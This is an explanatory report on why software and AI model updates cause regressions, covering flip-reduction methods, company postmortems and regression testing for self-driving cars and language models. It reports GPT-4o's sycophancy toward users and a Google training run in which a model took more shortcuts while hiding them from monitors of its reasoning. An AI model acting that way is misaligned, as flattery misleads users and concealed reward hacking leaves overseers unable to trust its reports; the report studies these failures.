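| Phi 1 → 1.5 | GSM8K | 2.01% → 1.97% | 30.0% → 27.0% |

The arrows in the last two columns of this table go from the ordinary update to the update with MUSCLE. The method worked best where the old and new models were about equally good, as on HellaSwag for Llama. It helped little where the old model was very weak. Imitating Phi 1, which solved hardly any of the maths problems, lowered the new version's accuracy by three points and barely reduced flips.

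The 41% reduction for Llama on HellaSwag is partly due to the higher accuracy. With Yan and colleagues' adjustment for error rates, the reduction is about 21%. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that accuracy rose because the adapter combines knowledge from both models. Some of the gain may also come from the extra training.

### Guarding against losses in preference training

In preference training there is often no single correct answer, so a developer needs another way to tell that the model has got worse. The FlipGuard method of Zhu and colleagues checks this for each training example. With DPO, it compares how probable the preferred answer is now with how probable it was before the training. With PPO, it compares the reward model's scores for the new and old answers. If the new model has become worse by more than a small margin, the method adds a penalty:

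- total loss = preference loss − γ × log(probability of the better answer)

The penalty applies only to examples that have got worse. It pushes the probability of the better answer back up, which counters the weakness in DPO's formula. The weight γ was 0.005 or 0.01 in the main experiments.

Zhu and colleagues then used GPT-4 Turbo to compare the answers from before and after preference training. In the DPO results below, a negative flip means that GPT-4 Turbo rated the later answer worse.

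| Training data | Negative flips without → with FlipGuard | Positive flips without → with FlipGuard |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 39.9% → 31.9% | 35.4% → 45.9% |
| Helpful and harmless answers | 32.2% → 28.3% | 50.0% → 44.1% |
| Summaries | 48.2% → 23.1% | 27.2% → 56.8% |
| Values and safety, in Chinese | 53.6% → 28.0% | 28.7% → 51.4% |

FlipGuard reduced negative flips in all four rows, but on the helpful and harmless answers it reduced positive flips by more. It also raised Mistral's maths score after DPO from 5.5% to 24.7%, recovering a little over half of the drop. Most of that gain came from the penalty itself, since applying it to every example, whether or not the model had got worse, gave 24.0%.

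The flip rates depend heavily on the judge. For ordinary DPO on general instructions, the negative flip rate was 39.9% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 24.1% with Meta's Llama 3 70B and 55.9% with a reward model. FlipGuard's rate was lower under all three judges, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. Zhu and colleagues did not use human judges because the test sets contained thousands of cases.

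### Making room for new categories

Ricci and colleagues address classifiers that have to learn additional categories. For each photo, a classifier scores every category and picks the one with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the correct category's score and the highest score among the others. When a photo's margin is small, the classifier's answer flips easily, and adding categories tends to shrink the margins.

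Their method gives every new category a bonus, *k*, during training:

- loss = −log(e^(correct category's score + its bonus) / sum of e^(score + bonus) over all categories)

The bonus is *k* for new categories and zero for old ones. Because it favors the new categories during training, the model has to separate the old ones more clearly to get them right. After training, the bonus is removed and the old categories keep their wider margins. To keep the new categories from losing too much accuracy, Ricci and colleagues also train the model to imitate both the old version and a new one trained in the ordinary way, with extra weight on the examples that each got right.

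In an experiment that added 500 categories to 500 old ones, the negative flip rate on the old categories fell from 9.2% to 6.1%, while the overall error rate stayed almost the same (32.9% and 32.8%). Three variants of positive-congruent training lowered the negative flip rate only to between 7.2% and 8.1%.

The overall error rate stayed steady while the rate on the old categories fell from 28.4% to 24.7%. The old and new categories have the same number of test photos, so the error rate on the new ones must have risen from about 37.4% to 40.8%. An owner who updated the software to recognise the new categories might reasonably prefer the ordinary version. The method also requires training an extra model and finding a suitable bonus for each dataset.

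### Predicting flips as they happen

If training can't prevent every flip, a service could try to spot risky requests and send them to the old version. Sheng and Lu tested several possible warning signs on small open models. Some come from one version alone, such as the confidence it assigns to its answer. Others compare the two versions, such as how much more probable the new answer is under the new version than under the old one.

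On the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, low confidence in the new version's answers was only a weak sign of a negative flip. Among all questions, the new version was less confident about a negative flip than about a question that wasn't one 59% to 63% of the time, where 50% is chance. The figure was 82% to 85% when flips were compared only with questions that both versions got right, but a service normally can't limit the comparison this way because it doesn't know which questions the old version answered correctly. Low confidence is also common on questions that both versions get wrong, and sending those back to the old version doesn't correct them.

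Comparing the versions helped more often on harder maths and programming, but the best signal varied from one update to the next. Combining signals rarely improved on the best single one. Yan and colleagues found something similar with images, where flips tended to occur on photos the model was uncertain about, but uncertainty did not clearly distinguish flips from other predictions.

Sheng and Lu then simulated sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. They highlight three cases:

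| Update and test | Flips caught by comparing versions | Flips caught by low confidence | Change in accuracy when comparing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 → 2.5, school maths | 26.7% | 40.0% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 → 3.1, short programs (MBPP) | 30.8% | 15.4% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 → 2, short programs (HumanEval) | 29.4% | 0.0% | +1.8 points |

Choosing requests at random would catch about 10% of the flips, so most of these signals carry some information. But sending a request back to the old version also gives up any improvement the new version had made on it, and in the first two cases this cancelled the benefit. Only Gemma showed a clear net gain, a small one of roughly three programs on a test of 164. The method repaired five of Gemma's 17 negative flips but lost about two other correct answers.

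Sheng and Lu also chose the signals after seeing the results, so a service that had to choose beforehand might do worse. Comparing versions requires keeping both models running and reading their internal probabilities, which customers of closed models generally can't do.

### The price of keeping every old success

A version with no negative flips must be right wherever its predecessor was right, which means giving the same answer when a question has only one correct answer. A developer can check this for stored cases, but for a new request nobody knows beforehand whether the old answer is right. The only certain way to avoid negative flips on all requests is to repeat every old answer, including the wrong ones, which would make the update no improvement.

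Partial imitation preserves old mistakes along with old successes, so a catalogue of the old model's errors stays more useful. In the ResNet-18 experiment, the old model had also made 79% of the errors made by a new version with ordinary training, and 92% of those made by one with positive-congruent training. A hospital with safeguards built around known errors might accept slightly lower accuracy in exchange, but a user without such safeguards would usually be better off with fewer errors.

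It is unclear how well these results carry over to the strongest current models. The experiments used image classifiers and language models with about nine billion weights or fewer, mostly on tasks with one correct answer. FlipGuard is the main exception in also using tasks without a single correct answer, and its judges' counts of flips differed by more than a factor of two. Programming tasks that take an agent hours are harder still, because the agent can succeed in many ways. Penalising every departure from the old version's steps would also penalise better solutions, so the developer would first need a reliable way to judge whether the finished program still does everything it should.

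## Why did developers' own tests miss the regressions?

Most of the tests missed the regressions because they didn't measure the behaviour that had changed, averaged it with too many unaffected cases, or ran under conditions unlike real use. The best evidence comes from three postmortems (accounts companies write after a failure), which cover seven faults. OpenAI published one in 2025, and Anthropic published one in 2025 and another in 2026.

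| Fault | First in use | Repair | Days in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters users | April 24, 2025 | April 29 | 5 |
| Claude requests go to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4 | 30 |
| Stray characters in Claude's answers | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 |
| Claude's most probable next word goes missing | August 26, 2025 | September 4 to 12, depending on the model | 9 to 17 |
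| Claude Code reasons less by default | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 |
| Claude Code loses its earlier reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 |
| Claude Code has to keep its text short | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 |

All seven were in use for less time than Waymo's school bus fault, which was on the road for about nine weeks. In two cases, the flattery and the reduced reasoning, the developer had some warning before the release but went ahead.

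### A version that users liked too much

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI moved ChatGPT's users to a new version of GPT-4o that was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, but also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

In the last stage of training, several reward signals rate the model's answers. One might rate whether an answer is correct and another whether users like it. The new version added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

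Two harmless changes can do this. Suppose, using invented numbers, each change moves 20% of the total weight from the main signal to signals that favour agreement.

| | Main signal | Signals favouring agreement | Total after one change (80:20) | Total after both (60:40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| Flattering answer | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.2 |

With either change alone, the candid answer still gets the higher total, so testing that change separately reveals no problem, but when both changes are made, training favours the flattering answer.

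OpenAI's pre-release evaluations of the combined model's maths, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but no release test measured it.

The only warning came from staff who talk to each new model before its release, some of whom felt that this one's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI trusted the good results of the user trial over their impression, and has since called this the wrong decision.

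The trial was poorly suited to finding this fault. People often like to hear that they are right, so a more flattering model is likely to get more approval. The training had rewarded the model for approval, and the trial measured approval again. Any harm from bad encouragement would also come later, when a user acted on it, so a thumbs-up recorded during the conversation can't reflect it.

Still, hindsight makes it easier to side with the testers. OpenAI does not report how often its testers had felt uneasy about earlier versions that turned out fine. If they had doubts about most releases, their doubts about this one were weak evidence of a problem.

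OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday, April 28, three days after completing the rollout, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it prominently, so users had little reason to connect the change in ChatGPT's manner with a new release.

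### Faults in a small share of requests

GPT-4o's flattery came from new weights. Claude's answers got worse in August and September 2025 without any change to its weights, because of three faults in the systems that ran the model.

The first regression began on August 5, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) puts the initial share at about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how the company distributed requests across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.

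A fault of this size is very hard to see in an average. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that a task is 20 percentage points more likely to fail on the wrong server:

- fall in average success at first = 0.8% × 20 points = 0.16 points
- fall in the worst hour = 16% × 20 points = 3.2 points

The first figure is fewer than two extra failures in 1,000 tasks, far less than the normal variation between test runs. Even that small increase would appear only if test requests were routed the same way as customers' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch such routing errors, so its earlier evaluations probably would have missed this one, however large it was.

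The average error rate also doesn't show how unevenly the fault affected users. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server, and their follow-up messages were then likely to go there too. Suppose 1,000 people send 100 requests each and 1% of all requests go wrong. The error rate is the same whether each person gets one bad answer or ten people get only bad answers, but in the second case the product doesn't work for those ten people.

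Commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, argued over which of these had happened. One thought that a single bad message hardly mattered. Others replied that the repeated routing must have affected some users much more than others, and objected that Anthropic had not published the full distribution. One commenter, who used Claude Code through a company account on Google's cloud service, had never noticed a decline, which fits Anthropic's figure that less than 0.0004% of requests there were misrouted.

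### Mistakes that the model repairs

The second fault of that summer was more visible. A wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to characters that didn't belong in the answer. A reply to an English question might have a Thai word in the middle, and code written by the model could contain obvious syntax errors.

A test for foreign characters would have been simple, and Anthropic later added one to its release process. Its existing evaluations had missed all three faults, partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A coding agent may write a line with a stray character, run the program, see the error message and correct the line. If the test grades only the finished program, the model passes. But the user waits longer and pays for the extra step, and in a conversation without a program to run, the model may not get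 a second attempt.

The third fault had a longer history. To choose each next token, which may be a word or part of one, Claude's software calculates a probability for every candidate, keeps the most probable ones and picks among them at random. Different steps of the calculation used numbers of different precision, so they could rank different tokens as the most probable, and the software sometimes dropped the most probable token.

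According to learn-anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial summary of Anthropic's post, the company added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024. Engineers who believed they had fixed the cause removed it in a rewrite on August 26, 2025. The removal exposed a deeper fault that the workaround had been hiding, in which a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable candidates sometimes returned completely wrong results.

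InfoQ reports that Mike Hearn, an outside programmer, found the apparent absence of unit tests the most interesting part of the story. A unit test checks one small piece of code by itself. Here it could have checked that the most probable candidate always stays on the list. Unlike an average score, that check has a definite right answer. The criticism is reasonable, but a test of the isolated code might well have passed, because the fault came and went depending on which operations ran before and after that code, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on.

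Users noticed the decline before Anthropic could explain it. The company found the first complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and began to investigate in late August as complaints became more frequent and persistent. Its privacy rules slowed the work because they limit engineers' access to conversations that users haven't submitted as feedback. Engineers also had no clear way to match online complaints with recent changes to the servers. When complaints jumped on August 29, the engineers did not immediately suspect the routine change made that day.

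### Tests on a different version of the product

Seven months later, Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Code. This time the faults were in the harness, the software around the model.

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model has access to the reasons for its previous edits at each step. Anthropic's servers also temporarily store recent conversations, which makes the next request cheaper. After a long break, the stored copy is gone and the servers have to process the whole conversation again. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic tried to reduce this cost by deleting old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour.

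Because of a bug, the software kept deleting the assistant's earlier reasoning at every later turn, leaving only the most recent block. When a programmer came back from a long lunch, the assistant still had its edits but not the reasons for them, so it might repeat a search or undo something it had done on purpose. The repeated deletions also disrupted the temporary store, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

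The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole program and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so a test that opens a new session and finishes in ten minutes would miss it.

Anthropic's staff do leave sessions idle, but they were not using quite the same product as customers. An experiment that ran only on internal servers made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

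Anthropic later gave the faulty code to two of its models for review. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 missed it. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one change, which Anthropic already knew was faulty. It therefore couldn't show whether the model would avoid flagging the many harmless changes, as a useful reviewer must.

### A word limit and a 3% drop

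Opus 4.7 tended to write at length. While preparing for its release, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code that limited the model to 25 words between actions and 100 words in its final answer, unless the task required more detail. The company tested the change for several weeks, found no regressions in the evaluations it ran, and released it with the new model on April 16.

When complaints continued, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations on each variant. One of these evaluations showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the limit on April 20.

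The drop could have escaped notice even in a relevant test. Suppose an evaluation has 500 tasks and the model normally solves 80% of them. The typical chance difference between two independent runs is then:

- standard error of the difference = √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 2.5 percentage points

A three-point drop is only slightly larger than this, so an engineer could easily dismiss it as noise. Running both versions on the same tasks helps, because some tasks are hard for both, but doesn't remove the problem. Finding the same drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation for Anthropic's result.

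Averaging across evaluations hides even more. If a company runs ten evaluations and one falls by three points while the others stay level, the average falls by only 0.3 points.

The instruction also applied to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which didn't need a limit because only Opus 4.7 was wordy. As a result, the release of Opus 4.7 made the coding assistant worse even for people who kept using the older models.

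### A loss that the tests did find

Claude Code's third change that spring was different, because Anthropic measured the loss beforehand and accepted it. Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen, so on March 4 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. In its tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster for most tasks. The company explained the change in a message inside the product.

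Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it at medium. On April 7, the company restored the higher default.

The tests may have measured the average loss correctly without showing how much the people who complained had lost. A small average loss can mean no loss on easy tasks and a large loss on hard ones. Someone who uses the assistant mainly for hard problems experiences most of that loss, and may not mind waiting longer for an answer. As with Tesla's rolling stops, the dispute was about what the product should do, and more tests of the same kind would not have settled it.

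### When complaints have several causes

The lower effort setting and the lost reasoning overlapped for twelve days, from March 26 to April 7. Anthropic introduced the word limit six days after fixing the lost reasoning. A user could therefore have seen the assistant get worse in March, recover in April and get worse again a week later. Someone who always chose high effort and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing until April 16. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that symptoms varied widely with when people used the product and which features they relied on.

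To the company, these complaints looked as general and inconsistent as ordinary feedback. The three faults of 2025 had caused the same confusion by producing different symptoms at different rates on different computers. An engineer who looks for a single cause will keep finding complaints that don't fit it.

Anthropic says users made the repairs possible by sending feedback from inside Claude Code or posting examples online that its engineers could reproduce.

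Overlapping changes also make pre-release testing harder. Three changes that can each be on or off give eight combinations. Testing the old version and each change alone covers only four. Any interaction between changes, such as the one OpenAI suspects in GPT-4o, would appear only in the other four. Anthropic likewise found that the word limit caused a regression when combined with other changes to the instructions.

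### When the measure improves and the behaviour doesn't

A test can also miss a problem because training has taught the model to do well on it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. The model sometimes earned a high score on a task by taking a shortcut instead of doing the work properly. Google penalises such shortcuts, but in this run it accidentally also applied the penalty to the reasoning the model wrote before answering.

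Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results showing that words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. Anyone monitoring the reasoning for such words would have seen a large improvement. But in the same results, features typical of shortcut solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

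If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the figures work out as follows for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, the number of shortcuts the model mentioned fell by only about 10%, although the telltale words fell by 61%. The model seems to have still mentioned most of its shortcuts, but in fewer or milder words, and the number it took without mentioning them roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer depend on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's explanation.

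Anthropic has more than once accidentally trained against its models' chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning they write out. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that such accidents can make a company's safety assessments untrustworthy. GPT-4o's thumbs-up signal is a milder case, since OpenAI used it on purpose. In both cases, the developer trained on something it also used as evidence that the model was behaving well.

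### What the developers chose to publish

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own postmortems, and outsiders can check only parts of them. A customer can save an answer with a stray Thai word in it, but can't see which server produced the answer or what share of other people's requests went wrong.

The choice of figures affects how serious a fault seems. When Anthropic first described the routing fault, on an incident page on September 9, 2025, it gave only "a small percentage" and an increase beginning August 29. Eight days later, its postmortem gave the peak of 16% and the 30% of Claude Code users. Both descriptions can be accurate, since the percentage over the whole month was presumably much lower than in the worst hour. Commenters on Hacker News noticed that Anthropic gave no comparable percentage for the fault that dropped the most probable word.

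In April 2026, Anthropic rejected suggestions that it had not been open about the problems with Claude Code, telling Fortune (2026) that it had documented the causes in full. Its postmortem confirmed that users' complaints were, as Willison (2026) put it, "grounded in real problems". But in the postmortem Anthropic gave only one evaluation result, the 3% drop, and did not say what the evaluation measured or how many others showed no change.

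The most believable parts of the companies' accounts are the admissions that embarrass them. OpenAI had little to gain from revealing that it released GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts, and Anthropic could have left out how many of its own checks the reasoning bug passed. The companies' claims about their intentions are harder to assess. Anthropic states that it never lowers quality because of high demand, and some commenters on Hacker News didn't believe it. The published details are consistent with three accidental faults, but nobody outside the company could examine the servers.

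All three postmortems also cover regressions that many users noticed and complained about. Like recall reports, they leave out faults that a company fixed quietly or never found, so readers can learn from them how tests fail but not how often.

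## Can regression testing keep an error catalogue current?

Regression testing can keep the existing entries in an error catalogue current, often within hours of an update, but it can't add errors that nobody has recorded. A catalogue that relies on it alone will therefore lose entries as developers fix old errors, without gaining new ones.

The procedure comes from ordinary software engineering. Take a clinic whose transcription software drops decimal points:

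1. **Record the failure.** A pharmacist notices that the software has turned a spoken dose of 0.5 milligrams into 5 milligrams, and saves the audio, the text and the version number.
2. **Reduce it to a repeatable case.** An engineer cuts the audio down to the shortest stretch that still produces the error.
3. **Set a pass condition.** The text must contain "0.5".
4. **Add the case to the suite,** the collection of all such cases.
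5. **Run the suite on every new release** before it goes into use.

If the new release fails the test case, the catalogue entry stays. If it passes, the clinic can mark the entry as fixed but should keep the test case, since the error may return in a later release.

### What changes when the software has learned its behaviour

Engineers normally reduce a failure to a short case by trial and error. They remove part of the input and run the software again, and if the failure is still there, the removed part didn't matter. But if the software behaves differently from run to run, the failure may disappear by chance. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) studies this problem in a mobile robot and in a lift controller that assigns lifts partly at random.

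The pass condition is also harder to write, because a patient's visit can be summarised in thousands of acceptable ways, while "0.5" has only one correct transcription. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends borrowing methods that check relations between inputs and outputs instead of exact wording. For example, a summary shouldn't contain a drug that the doctor never mentioned, and listing the same drugs in a different order shouldn't change the doses. These checks allow harmless variation, but a summary can pass all of them and still leave out the diagnosis.

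Fixing one case may also leave similar cases broken. If the developer adds the pharmacist's recording to the training data, the new model may get 0.5 right and still turn 0.25 into 25. A catalogue entry such as "drops decimal points" therefore needs many test cases, with different doses, drugs and speakers.

Finally, a fault in the testing software can produce wrong verdicts without causing a crash, as Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026) warn in *One Verdict Is Not Enough*. They test world models, which learn to predict how a scene will develop, on pairs of possible and impossible videos. They run each test under four fixed configurations, because a model may pass under one and fail under another. They report failed runs and inconclusive tests separately, so that a broken test isn't mistaken for a model error.

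### Replaying old drives

Developers of self-driving cars can build test cases from ordinary driving, because the cars record their sensor readings and the outputs of each software component. *Scenario-Based Test Reduction and Prioritization for Multi-Module Autonomous Driving Systems* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) describes how this works for a new traffic light detector. The developer feeds it the recorded camera images and compares its outputs with the old detector's. If the old detector reported a red light and the new one reports green, there may be a regression. An engineer still has to check, because a better detector will also disagree with the old one wherever the old one was wrong.

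Replay is less suitable for testing driving decisions. If the new software brakes half a second earlier than the old version, the recorded images no longer match the car's position, and the recorded driver behind can't react to the change. Developers therefore also use simulation, in which a computer generates the sensor readings and other road users can respond to the car.

Developers can retest a large catalogue quickly in simulation. Deng and colleagues cite a figure of 25,000 virtual Waymo vehicles driving eight million miles a day. A virtual fleet that size could drive 10,000 half-mile scenarios in a few minutes.

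*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) points out that retraining the driving software or replacing a sensor model can change which differences between simulation and reality matter. Evidence that a simulator was realistic enough for the old release may therefore need rechecking for the new one.

### When the same simulation gives different results

A regression test is easiest to interpret if the same software always gets the same result. Many driving simulations are what engineers call flaky, meaning that the result can change even when the software and the test haven't. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) gives an example in which a simulated car avoids a cyclist in one run and hits the cyclist in another, although the software and the starting scene are identical.

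Amini and colleagues tested five combinations of simulator and driving software. The share of tests that switched between pass and fail ranged from 1% to 74%. Repeating each test and keeping the worst result revealed 12 to 888 more failures than running each test once.

In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 short scenarios ten times each in CARLA, a widely used simulator. In 96 of them (43.6%), the number of traffic violations or other failures varied between runs. Collisions with other vehicles were among the results that varied most. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios varied, but those tests used different driving software and easier scenarios. Both figures count any change in the number of failures, so some of these scenarios may have failed in every run.

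Most of the variation began when the simulator set up the scene. In 217 of the CARLA scenarios, the runs had diverged by the third set of sensor readings. Tiny differences then grew until another car cut in ahead of the test vehicle in one run and stayed behind it in the next.

*DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower rate for Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Of 6,158 scenarios, 187 (3%) had collisions that occurred in some runs but not others. In one scenario, the car sometimes turned left from the wrong lane and hit a waiting vehicle, but it avoided the collision in 16 of 20 runs.

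Suppose a catalogue entry describes a collision that has a 20% chance of occurring each time its scenario is run. If a new release doesn't change that rate, an engineer who runs the scenario once has an 80% chance of seeing a pass and might wrongly mark the error as fixed. The engineer would need 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Huai and colleagues remove the variation by testing only the planning component, which always gives the same output for the same input. Their method uses recorded messages to work out what the planner received at each moment, then replays exactly those inputs. The resulting tests reliably reproduced 658 collision failures from the full simulations and cut the time needed to reproduce failures by 44% to 78%.

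Another remedy is to run a case in several simulators and favour results on which they agree, as described in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025). Some researchers discard flaky tests. This is risky for an error catalogue, because a flaky test may be one in which the car only just avoids a collision, and a small change to the software could make the collision happen every time.

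### Choosing what to rerun

A developer without thousands of virtual cars may have to leave out part of the test suite. To shorten driving recordings, Deng and colleagues describe each moment as a list of objects, such as a red traffic light or a moving pedestrian. Their software then trims long stretches with the same description, removes duplicates and puts rare situations first. In tests on Apollo, it shortened the recordings by more than 34%, and the remaining parts still revealed 99% of the faults found with the full recordings.

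The researchers had inserted those faults deliberately, and faults from real updates may be harder to find. The result also depends on what the descriptions include. If they have no field for a school bus's stop arm, the software could treat buses with the arm out and buses with the arm in as duplicates.

*Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026) takes a different approach for manufacturers that sell one car in many configurations. Its method, CRISP, uses the results from before the update to decide how many configurations to test again:

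- difference = highest danger score in the scenario − lowest danger score in the scenario
- if the difference is below a set threshold, rerun only the most dangerous configuration
- otherwise, rerun all of them

This assumes that configurations that behaved alike before the update will still behave alike afterward, which is most plausible if the update makes no major structural change.

A third method trains a model to pick the tests most likely to reveal unsafe driving. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) describes such a tool, SDC-Scissor. All three methods use past information to predict where the new version might fail, so they are least reliable when an update causes failures in situations that caused no trouble before.

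### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo requires a separate release decision for every new software version and delays the release if the review finds critical problems, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes one part of the review, in which engineers run the candidate software through a set of simulated conflicts and combine the predicted collisions and serious injuries into an overall result. They check the simulator by comparing some of its results with runs on a test track.

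The fullest public account is by Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, who work at Waymo. They list twelve criteria, and these five are the most relevant to regressions:

| Criterion | What the reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| Collision avoidance testing | Simulated conflicts that other road users cause, compared with a benchmark such as a model of an attentive human driver |
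| Predicted collision risk | Predicted collisions per million miles, compared with human drivers and earlier releases |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and delays to other vehicles, compared with target rates |
| Rules of the road | Scores on groups of test scenarios, and rates of selected violations |
| Field safety | Problems that appear while the cars are in service |

The specialist responsible for each criterion writes a report on the new release. A committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation based on the reports, and Waymo's Safety Board decides whether to approve the release. The board also sets its conditions, including how quickly it reaches the fleet, how many miles the cars may drive and how those miles are divided among cities.

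No single criterion automatically decides whether a release is approved, although Favarò and colleagues mention that single events have blocked one. They leave out the numerical targets, so outsiders can't tell how many old failures a candidate may repeat and still pass.

For collision avoidance and traffic rules, Waymo sets minimum scores for whole groups of scenarios. A new release could therefore fail a scenario that the old one passed and still reach the minimum. Group minimums are reasonable for judging overall risk, because requiring a perfect record might block a much safer release. But anyone maintaining an error catalogue needs the individual results as well as the group score.

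### Regression tests for language models

Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, made an early case for adapting regression testing to language models that change behind a web service. They used four prompts to ask five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family to identify toxic comments. The tests covered 1,000 comments from a general website and 174 discussions from GitHub, a site for programmers. They paired each model with every newer one, which gave ten possible updates and 80 comparisons across the prompts and the two sets of texts.

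Accuracy fell in 47 of the 80 comparisons. Overall, 10.9% of answers went from right to wrong. Even when accuracy rose, at least one previously correct answer almost always became wrong.

When OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 Turbo in June 2023, accuracy on the general comments fell by 9.6 percentage points with a simple instruction but rose by 4.1 points when the prompt also included two examples. A regression test should therefore store the prompt with the case, and a developer who changes the prompt has to rerun the suite.

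Since individual answers flip so often, Ma and colleagues recommend testing groups of similar cases and raising an alarm only if a group's score falls by more than a set amount. The groups should be narrow enough to show where the losses are. In the GitHub test, toxic discussions made up only 42.5% of the set but accounted for 90% of the regressions, which an average over all discussions would have hidden.

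Gains and losses can still cancel out within a group, as they can in an overall average. A sensible compromise is to base the release decision on the group score and the catalogue on the individual results.

ReCatcher, a newer tool, applies regression testing to code that language models write. In *ReCatcher*, Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) had each model write ten programs for every task. The tool then checked whether the programs worked, looked for common faults in the code, and measured the speed and memory use of the correct programs. The tasks came from HumanEval+, which has 164 small algorithm problems, and BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 tasks closer to everyday programming.

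The next table shows what changed between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, in percentage points.

| Problem in the program | HumanEval+ | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong result | 4.2 fewer | 12.2 more |
| Missing import or declaration | 10.7 more | 51.6 more |
| Syntax error | 0.1 more | 2.6 more |
| Unnecessary "else" | 4.4 fewer | 1.1 fewer |

A company that tested GPT-4o only on the algorithm problems would have seen more correct programs and a moderate rise in missing imports, which are lines that load code from elsewhere and that many programs need to run. On the everyday tasks, GPT-4o did worse on both counts. Missing imports were the most common new fault, but they may have been easy to repair, because a programmer or a simple tool can often add the line.

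Abbassi and colleagues report the net change in each type of fault, so their figures don't show how many individual tasks got better or worse.

Agents are harder to test because they can take different steps each time. *AgentAssay* (2026) counts a change as a regression only if an agent's quality has fallen by a statistically significant amount. In its hypothetical example, an agent sends 93% of customers' requests to the right department before an update and 71% afterwards. A tester would need about 45 requests per version to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop, or about 2,900 per version if the drop were from 93% to 91%.

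### Three thousand trials for one rare error

Rare errors make retesting expensive. Suppose an error occurs once in 1,000 trials on average. The chance that a single trial shows no failure is 0.999, so the number of trials (*n*) needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure is:

- chance of no failure in *n* trials = 0.999^*n*
- 0.999^*n* ≤ 0.05
- *n* ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.999 ≈ 2,995

That is about 3,000 trials. An error that occurs once in ten trials needs only 29.

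The trials have to differ in the ways that could trigger the error. Running a perfectly repeatable simulation 3,000 times gives the same result each time. For a school bus test, the engineers would have to vary the type of bus, the traffic, the light and the position of the car.

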